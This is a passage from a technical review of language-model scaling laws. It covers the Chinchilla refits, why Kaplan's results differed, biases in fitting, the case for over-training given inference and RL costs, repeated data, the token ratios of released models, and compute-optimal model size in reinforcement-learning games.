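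The refit is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues found it consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP or more. At 10^26 FLOP, that means models of about 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters. The constant b is especially poorly determined. When they put the five discarded runs back, b rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650.

To check their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to the 217 rebuilt runs below 10^21 FLOP. They got parameter exponents of 0.56 to 0.57, depending on how the program measured error. At 10^26 FLOP, their constants imply an even larger model, with 2.0 to 2.3 trillion parameters and only 3 or 4 tokens per parameter. The same experiments therefore support growing parameters and tokens at similar rates, but they leave the best ratio of tokens to parameters at large scale uncertain by a factor of several.

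### Why Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the older study was wrong because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Two studies from 2024 found that the schedule explains little of the gap between the two results. How the researchers counted parameters explains much more of it.

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of numbers called an embedding. The size of this table is the number of tokens in the vocabulary multiplied by the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width, so the embedding takes up a large share of a small model and very little of a large one. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted this relation to the Chinchilla models:

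N_total = N_rest + 47,491 × N_rest^(1/3)

By this formula, the embedding makes up 83% of a model with 1 million other parameters, 18% with 100 million, and 1% with 10 billion. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out when counting parameters and compute, and their smallest models had under a thousand parameters. As models grow, the part they counted grows faster than the whole, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute than it did.

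To test this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, then analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. The exponent relating optimal parameter count to compute was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team reported. The underlying relation is not a power law at these sizes, so the fitted exponents apply only within that range.

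They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding gave 0.74. Switching from a learning-rate schedule like that of Kaplan and colleagues to one like Chinchilla's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. These models are tiny and saw only 16 tokens of text at a time, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models.

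The same analysis accounts for another disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the lowest achievable loss falls as C^−0.057, while in the refitted Chinchilla formula the loss above its floor falls as C^−0.178. Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula with no floor. When Pearce and Song fitted that formula to their artificial curves, again without the embedding, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069, much closer to Kaplan's.

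Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then corrected its setup one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. Their 16 models had 5 million to 901 million parameters, and they ran the experiment on two collections of web text. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.88 and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The reproduction started from the uncorrected 0.88.

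| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to that of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in the count | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues probably used one table for both this layer and the embedding, so they excluded both from their compute estimates. This understated compute by roughly 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest.

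Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 updates, or about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models would have done best with fewer tokens than that in total, so they needed extra text just to finish warming up. Once models were large enough to avoid this problem, the best number of tokens grew slowly and the best model size grew quickly, which raised the exponent for model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

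The final correction concerned the optimiser. The older study used about 524,000 tokens per update, so the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and a smoothing setting separately for each model size. On RefinedWeb, the best number of tokens per parameter then stayed between 14 and 16 across all budgets, compared with 8 to 1,536 in the first row of the table. When extended to Chinchilla's budget, the fit predicts an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

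The last row comes from training with a constant learning rate, so gradual decay is not necessary for near-equal growth. Decay still lowers the loss substantially, so a developer would want it in a real training run.

The two studies explain the gap differently. Pearce and Song matched 0.73 without considering warm-up, while Porian and colleagues got 0.72 by combining well-tuned optimiser settings with the old warm-up and the old count. Matching 0.73 does not identify the cause, because several combinations of errors can produce a number near it. The step-by-step experiment is more informative, though the effect of each correction might depend on their order.

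Porian and colleagues also tuned their optimiser settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They think this is unlikely because tuning matters most for small models, where the original settings already favoured high ratios.

Their experiment is the strongest independent support for near-equal growth because its data are new. But it covers only models with under 1 billion parameters, and the researchers expect the errors they corrected to fade at larger scales. Evidence from larger developers is more mixed. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 team also found roughly equal growth, while DeepSeek found roughly proportional growth with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. DeepSeek's exponent on OpenWebText2 was 0.578, above the 0.52 measured on the same text by Porian and colleagues, who suggest that DeepSeek may have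 repeated some of the text because the collection is small.

### Errors in counting parameters

The Chinchilla paper lists parameter counts and layer dimensions for 50 models. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the standard formula to those dimensions and found that every result differed from the listed count, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Replacing a factor of 4 with 5 in the formula's attention term reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts.

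They refitted the loss formula with all three sets of counts, using the code and rebuilt data of Besiroglu and colleagues. The best ratio was near 20 tokens per parameter with each set. For each tenfold increase in compute, it fell by 1.2 tokens per parameter with the listed counts and 0.6 with the standard ones, but the uncertainty is too wide to say whether this difference is real.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by a constant c has little effect. The size penalty a/N^α equals (a × c^α)/(cN)^α, so the fit can compensate by changing a and keeping α the same. The best ratio of tokens to parameters does shift, but equally at every compute budget.

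Adding a constant to every parameter count is more serious, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so bends the curve. They added or subtracted between about 4 million and 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 with the largest subtraction to 0.48 with the largest addition. With β at its refitted value of 0.366, the parameter exponent falls from 0.65 to 0.43 across that range. Leaving out the embedding also subtracts parameters, though the amount varies with model size, and it raises the exponent towards Kaplan and colleagues' figure.

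These tests show that plausible counting errors in the Chinchilla paper do not overturn its ratio, but the ratio could still be wrong because every fit used the same reconstructed losses.

### Bias in isoFLOP profiles

Czech and colleagues tested the isoFLOP parabola fits on noise-free artificial data generated from the Chinchilla formula with its rounded constants, so they knew the right answer.

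The true curve is lopsided whenever α and β differ, but a parabola is symmetrical, so its fitted minimum lands slightly to one side of the true minimum. The shift is the same proportion at every budget, so the fitted exponent is exact but the estimated best number of tokens is always too low. The error was 0.3% when model sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. On an artificial curve where α was three times β, the error over the widest range was 23%.

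Poorly placed experiments cause larger errors. Researchers must choose which model sizes to try before they know the best one. The fitted exponent is unaffected if their guesses are off by the same factor at every compute budget, but it changes if the guesses drift further off as the budget grows, and the error then increases with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both kinds of error in the published profiles for Chinchilla, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama 3.

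For Llama 3, they read the losses off the published graph. At the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter model, the isoFLOP fit recommended about 60% more training tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. They estimate that this error wasted 6.5% of that compute, or $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). The two methods nearly agreed after they removed runs far from the minimum of each loss curve and compute budgets whose curves were nearly flat.

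In the same comparison on the rebuilt Chinchilla data, the estimated waste was 37.9% of the compute before this filtering and 12.5% after it. These estimates assume that the loss formula is correct and that the direct fit is accurate, which is a strong assumption for the Chinchilla data. Czech and colleagues found that even perfect data barely constrain a and b. In one artificial example, the fit was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to some combinations of constants than to others.

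They recommend the direct fit anyway, but simplify it. For any chosen α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, a and b immediately, so the program only has to search over α and β. On artificial data with no built-in bias, the direct fit's estimates of the exponent had about an eighth of the variance of the isoFLOP method's.

### Choices in the fitting

These problems are common in scaling research. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described their curve-fitting method, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measurements or the trained models. Thirteen included models with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey includes a checklist of details to report, such as the range of model sizes and the optimiser's starting values.

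Li and colleagues also varied these choices themselves, on the rebuilt Chinchilla data, on the runs of Porian and colleagues, and on new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Several choices moved the result:

- Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP. Fitting only runs with at least 22 gave a best ratio above 22.
- Dropping the largest models shifted the best ratio substantially.
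- Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of the best one for each, changed the fitted law dramatically.
- On the rebuilt Chinchilla data, starting the optimiser from the published constants gave almost the same constants back, although a full search found a better fit.

The first result is troubling because a study can confirm whatever ratio its designers assumed. If every run uses D = 20N, the data penalty b/D^β becomes (b/20^β)/N^β, which has the same form as the size penalty a/N^α. When α and β are close, the two penalties are almost impossible to tell apart, and the runs contain little information about other ratios.

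*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested how well formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict loss at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss at those other ratios, and the formula of Kaplan and colleagues explained 50%. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size on varied amounts of text, so their result avoids the worst of this problem.

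Several formulas may fit even a well-designed set of runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei applied a standard fitting procedure to four sets of runs, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data and the Llama 3 data. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and extrapolated all the fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

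Better optimisation would narrow that range, because some of the standard fits were well short of the best possible, but it would not remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75. All the comparisons on real data held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so they measure uncertainty about the loss but not about the best ratio.

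The formula's assumption that the two penalties simply add up may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) instead raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power γ:

L(N, D) = E + (a/N^α + b/D^β)^γ

When γ is not 1, the value of extra text depends on the size of the model. In a test on runs from Farseer, an earlier scaling study, this formula's error on models larger than any in the fit was 0.47, against 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula. On the most distant predictions the errors were almost the same, at 2.32 for this formula and 2.46 for Chinchilla's.

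A positive γ does not change how a developer should split a budget, because the split that minimises a sum also minimises any positive power of it. The best number of parameters still grows as C^(β/(α+β)). But a fit with γ may give different values of α, β, a and b, so constants from the two formulas are not interchangeable.

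## Why do developers depart from the Chinchilla ratio?

The Chinchilla ratio covers only pre-training compute. Developers also pay for RL and for every answer the model gives users, and both cost more with a larger model. Developers who expect heavy use therefore have a reason to build a smaller model and train it on more tokens than the ratio gives, which is called over-training. The amount of available text limits how far they can do this.

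### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the original problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2N × D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model processes in use, including users' prompts. Each token takes only a forward pass, so it requires 2N FLOPs instead of the 6N required in training.

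At the Chinchilla split, αa/N^α equals βb/D^β. With the cost of use included, the condition for the best model becomes

αa/N^α = (βb/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

Adding 1% to the parameters raises the compute for both training and use by 1%, while adding 1% to the training tokens raises only the training part. Extra parameters are therefore worthwhile only if they lower the loss by more than the same proportion of extra tokens would. If the model processes three times as many tokens in use as in training, the two parts take equal compute, so the parameters must lower the loss by twice as much. The size penalty a/N^α then has to be larger relative to the data penalty, which means a smaller model trained on more text. If the model is never used, the two increases must lower the loss equally, which is the Chinchilla condition.

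Sardana and colleagues solved the equation numerically, with constants close to the published Chinchilla ones. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice was a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. It needed 28% less compute for training and use combined. Light use changed the best choice only slightly, so matching a 7-billion-parameter model over 100 billion tokens of use took 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times as much training text.

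The case for small models is stronger when measured in money than in FLOP, because chips run less efficiently when a model is used than when it is trained. Chips typically reach 40% to 60% of their peak speed in training, but can fall to about 1% when a model generates text one token at a time. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but Sardana and colleagues estimated that it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

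The argument assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training starts. It also assumes that people use models with equal loss equally, although a smaller model answers faster and people might use it more.

### A half-size model in numbers

The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues show what a smaller model costs to train. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

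- Size penalty: 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.0815
- Data penalty: 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0752
- Loss: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Halving the parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or about 1.27, raising it to 0.1037. For the loss to stay the same, the data penalty must fall to 0.0530, about 70% of its old value. That takes (1/0.704)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.6 times as many tokens, or 3.65 trillion. Training compute rises 30%, from 5.9 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

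At inference, the smaller model uses 2 × 35 billion = 7 × 10^10 fewer FLOP per token, so it makes up for its extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The table extends the calculation to other model sizes, all with a loss of 1.974, and gives compute in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total after 1 trillion tokens of use | Total after 10 trillion | Total after 100 trillion |
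|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.40 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 50 billion | 2.08 trillion | 42 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 106 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 78 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 811 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59 |

The best of the four sizes falls from 50 billion to 20 billion parameters as use grows a hundredfold. As the model shrinks, the training compute needed to reach the target loss rises slowly at first and then steeply. Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the total of 0.157 that the target loss allows, so by this formula no amount of training text would be enough to reach the target.

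### How well the formulas predict over-trained models

The last rows of the table depend on runs with far more tokens per parameter than most of those behind the formula. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such runs are predictable. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. When they held the ratio fixed and increased compute, the loss above its floor followed a power law. The exponent was nearly the same at every ratio from 20 upwards, though the coefficient varied.

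They then fitted the formula to five small runs, which together used 300 times less compute, and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. Predictions of test scores were less reliable. For the same model, the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was within 3.6% of the measured rate, but for a different model, the prediction for one common-sense test was off by about 80% on two of the three collections.

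Sardana and colleagues were less encouraging about extreme ratios. They trained 47 models at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. The loss kept falling throughout. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of more training text, and no version of the formula fitted the smallest model's longest runs well.

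The two results are compatible. One of the five runs that Gadre and colleagues fitted already had 320 tokens per parameter, so their test at 640 only doubled the ratio, whereas Sardana and colleagues extrapolated a fit a hundredfold. The 35-billion-parameter row in the table above is therefore fairly reliable, but the 20-billion-parameter row probably understates how much text is required.

Gadre and colleagues left open whether the benefits of over-training last through later stages of training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where they do not. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always helped. After fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3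 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

Springer and colleagues' explanation for the decline is that longer pre-training makes a model's parameters more sensitive, so a change of the same size does more damage to what the model has learned. The saved versions they compared came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, they trained new models of 15 million to 90 million parameters and saw the same growing sensitivity. They did not find the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not test RL. The effect is a reason for caution at thousands of tokens per parameter, but it provides little evidence about a ratio of 100.

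Some uses of a model favour over-training even more than ordinary chat does. On a problem with a checkable answer, a developer can let the model try many times and keep a correct attempt, and a smaller model gets more attempts for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas for this case to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. At equal training compute, and with 2 × 10^9 FLOP of inference compute per answer token, a 37-million-parameter model gets 27 attempts and a 455-million-parameter model gets two. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, the smaller model solved 49.9% of the problems at least once, against 27.3% for the larger, the best of the models trained near the Chinchilla ratio.

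The over-trained models did better on all eight tasks. They also did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it, though the best ratio was then somewhat lower according to their formulas. All the models were very small by current standards. On one set of school science questions, the over-trained models came out ahead, but both kinds solved less than 0.2% of the problems before fine-tuning.

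### When text runs short

Over-training uses more text, but good text is scarce in many languages and specialised subjects. Developers who run out can make several passes, called epochs, through the same data.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth in about 400 training runs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

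D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth compared with fresh text. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. All the repeats after the first pass are together worth at most about 15 epochs of fresh text (the fitted constant R*), so the total can't exceed about 16. They also fitted a similar limit on the value of extra parameters and concluded that a developer with a fixed stock of text should increase epochs slightly faster than model size.

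In this formula, extra epochs can become worthless but never harmful. In practice, they can raise the loss on new text because the model starts to memorise its training text, as Muennighoff and colleagues had seen at 44 epochs. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens in full, and added a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token.

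Fuller versions of this formula lead to a different recommendation from that of Muennighoff and colleagues. They predict that, beyond a certain amount of compute, the best choice is a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that was optimal under each formula. They compared the models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) at 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

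| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The best setting also depends on the training method. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain much of the apparent disagreement about how the best number of epochs changes with model size. They compared every run on repeated text with a run of the same size on fresh text, and found that the extra loss depends almost entirely on RN/U, the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues use. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models should train for fewer epochs. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters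 to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grows in proportion to the model, RN/U stays the same, so the best number of epochs hardly changes.

They also measured the value of repeated tokens directly. A token repeated in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. For a developer with a fixed stock of text, they calculate that model size and epochs should grow together until about five or six epochs, after which a larger model or more epochs would raise the loss. Along that path, the best ratio is 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, compared with 25 for fresh text.

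These models had at most about 2 billion parameters, so the exact epoch counts may not carry over to large ones. The finding that a few epochs do little harm has held up since 2023, but the formula, which leaves out overfitting, has not. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that the Chinchilla assumption of separate penalties for model size and data fails when text is repeated.

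### Ratios in released models

Published token counts show that developers have moved far from 20 tokens per parameter, especially for small models. The newest example here is Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The announcement, *Inkling* (2026), reports 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and 45 trillion training tokens.

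| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
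| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Inkling, all parameters | 2026 | 975 billion | 45 trillion | 46 |
| Inkling, active parameters | 2026 | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1,098 |

Sardana and colleagues report the token counts for the three small Llama models, and Roberts and colleagues report those for Google's open Gemma models. The token count for Llama 3 405B comes from dividing Meta's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by six times the model's parameter count. Llama 2 7B was trained on roughly 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended 20, not about 290 times as Roberts and colleagues state.

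Meta trained its largest and smallest Llama 3 models on similar amounts of text, but their ratios of training tokens to parameters differ by a factor of almost 50. The largest stayed within about a factor of two of the Chinchilla ratio, while the smallest, which many people run on modest hardware, went far beyond it.

Inkling has two ratios because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute then depends on the active parameters:

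C ≈ 6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Using all 975 billion parameters for every token would take 24 times as much compute. But how much the model can store depends on all of its parameters, because different tokens use different experts.

The models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained used every parameter on every token, so a single parameter count, N, could measure both capacity and compute per token. Inkling uses only some of its parameters on each token, so neither its ratio of tokens to active parameters nor its ratio of tokens to total parameters is directly comparable with 20. For Inkling's training compute, the 20-to-1 rule gives a dense model of about 300 billion parameters, which is between Inkling's active and total counts. Calling Inkling 55 times over-trained based on its active parameters would ignore most of the model.

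### Paying for rollouts

RL adds to the cost of size because the developer pays for every rollout at the model's size: 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 8 if the model also learns from it. With D_RL for the number of rollout tokens and c for the FLOP per parameter spent on each, lifetime compute becomes

6ND + cN × D_RL + 2N × D_inf

The factor in the condition for the best model grows to 1 + (c × D_RL + 2 × D_inf)/(6D). At c = 8, a rollout token counts four times as much as a token served to a user.

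In the earlier example, the 35-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP more pre-training compute than the 70-billion-parameter one but saves 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP on each rollout token. The savings from RL alone would offset the extra pre-training compute after about 640 billion tokens, or 64 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens. Runs of that size now exist. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100 million rollouts in the training of Reflection's Beam model and judges that RL now generally uses more compute than pre-training.

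Reiner Pope, a co-founder of the chip company MatX, tried to estimate the combined effect in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that when one quantity falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest near the point where they are equal. He therefore suggested spending about a third of total compute each on pre-training, RL and inference. The compute for each is proportional to the number of active parameters, N, so N cancels out. After rough allowances for hardware running more slowly in RL and inference, the three token counts are broadly similar.

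Pope then guessed that one leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens. If it trained on about that many tokens and had 100 billion active parameters, it would be over-trained by a factor of 100, since it would need only 2 trillion under the 20-to-1 rule. He presented this as guesswork because companies do not publish their traffic or scaling laws.

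The equal-cost rule is only approximate. When costs follow power laws, the total is lowest at a ratio of training cost to use cost that is set by their exponents and need not be 1. In the table of equal-loss models above, training and use cost about the same for the best model at 10 trillion tokens of use (7.7 and 7.0). Training costs six times as much as use at 1 trillion tokens, and half as much at 100 trillion. The hundredfold figure also relies on a guess of 100 billion active parameters and on a ratio of 20 taken from models that are not mixtures of experts. Pope's argument supports heavy over-training of widely used models, but the hundredfold figure is weak evidence about any particular model.

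Developers have run RL on large models despite the cost of rollouts. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes an RL run on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already been through extensive RL. The run raised the model's score on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, from 44.2% to 50.0%. A company that starts from someone else's model cannot change the model's size, so it only has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price of the rollouts.

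The saving from a smaller model also depends on the assumption that two models with equal pre-training loss are equally good starting points for RL. The Chinchilla experiments provide no evidence on this because they stopped at pre-training. If the larger model learns more from each rollout, it needs fewer rollouts, and part of the saving disappears.

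## Is there a best split between model size and experience in reinforcement learning?

In most of the games and simulations that researchers have tested, one model size does best for a given compute budget, and that size grows as a power of the budget, as it does in pre-training. The exponent ranges from about 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the game and training method. In some games, though, the pattern does not hold for larger models or larger budgets.

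The evidence comes from agents that learn to act in a game or simulated world from the rewards they collect. Unlike language models, these agents start RL with random parameters and no pre-training, so all their training compute goes into RL. Their equivalent of a training token is an interaction, or frame, in which the agent observes the state of the game and chooses an action. Compute is roughly proportional to N × E, where N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model therefore gets less experience, just as a larger language model gets less text in pre-training.

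### Why reward is an awkward yardstick

Hoffmann and colleagues could fit smooth curves to their language models' loss because it falls smoothly. Agents are usually scored by their return, the total reward collected in one attempt at the game, averaged over many attempts. Return need not rise smoothly with skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

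The curve of return against compute is therefore uneven, and its shape depends partly on the rewards the game's designer chose. If the bonus were 50 points, the same agents would produce a different curve.

Even if equal increases in return do not reflect equal improvements in skill, researchers can still find the best model size at a budget they have tested, because they only need to know which agent did best. The uneven scale becomes a problem when they want to predict the return at a budget they have not tested.

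### Using compute as the yardstick

Hilton and colleagues replaced return with what they call intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to reach an agent's return with a model of any size in the same family. Suppose a small model needs 2 × 10^15 FLOP to average 15 points, a medium one 10^15 and a large one 3 × 10^15. Every agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, however much compute its own training used.

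By definition, the best agent at each budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget. The points along this frontier form a straight line, and all the irregularity of the reward disappears. Across their games, Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I followed a formula much like Chinchilla's, without the floor:

I^(−k) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

The first term is the penalty for a small model and the second is the penalty for too little experience. N_c, E_c, α_N and α_E are fitted constants, and the definition of I fixes k through 1/k = 1/α_N + 1/α_E. Setting the derivative to zero at fixed compute, as in the Chinchilla derivation, gives

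N* ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

In the hard version of StarPilot, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, so the exponent is 1/(1 + 0.85) = 0.54.

The experiments covered three games from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, each in an easy and a hard version. The agents played for 200 million interactions, with networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size. Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, for up to 82.6 billion interactions, and on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. When they varied the width of the networks, the exponent for the best model size was:

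| Task | Exponent for model size | Model growth for 10 times the compute | Growth in experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.40 to 0.42 | 2.5 to 2.6 times | 3.8 to 4.0 times |
| CoinRun | 0.43 to 0.46 | 2.7 to 2.9 times | 3.5 to 3.7 times |
| StarPilot | 0.54 to 0.65 | 3.5 to 4.5 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |
| Handwritten digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.5 to 6.3 times | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 5.8 times | 1.7 times |

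Hilton and colleagues raise the possibility that the exponent would be about 0.5 in every domain if measured carefully enough, but they consider their own results inconclusive. They took snapshots of each run at different points, whereas the Chinchilla experiments used a separate run for each training budget, with its own learning-rate schedule. Hilton and colleagues note that their method was closer to the one that gave Kaplan and colleagues 0.73 for language.

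The exponent matters greatly for forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the training compute for a transformative AI system by starting from the size of the human brain and applying a law of this kind. If the best size grows as C^0.5, a model 1,000 times as large needs a million times the compute. If it grows as C^0.76, as in the Dota 2 runs, the model needs about 9,000 times the compute.

### How much experience per parameter?

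Even if the exponents agreed, the 20-to-1 ratio would not carry over from language models to games. Hilton and colleagues' fit for the hard version of StarPilot gives a best size of about 400,000 parameters at 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The 20-to-1 rule gives about 27 million parameters for a language model with the same budget.

Much of this gap comes from the type of network. The StarPilot agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters at many positions in an image, so each interaction took about 2,100 FLOP per parameter. A language model uses 6 per token. Hilton and colleagues therefore suggest measuring size in FLOP per forward pass when comparing very different networks. But the StarPilot fit also implies about 250 interactions per parameter, so the task itself seems to need more experience than language does.

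They suspect that delayed rewards are part of the reason. When a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, the agent needs more attempts to identify that action. The digit task let them adjust this delay, or horizon, from 1 step to 256. The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Once the second amount is much larger than the first, a longer horizon multiplies the experience needed by the same factor for every model size, so the ratio changes and the exponent stays the same. For a model of the same size, compute-efficient training takes around 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task with the shortest horizon.

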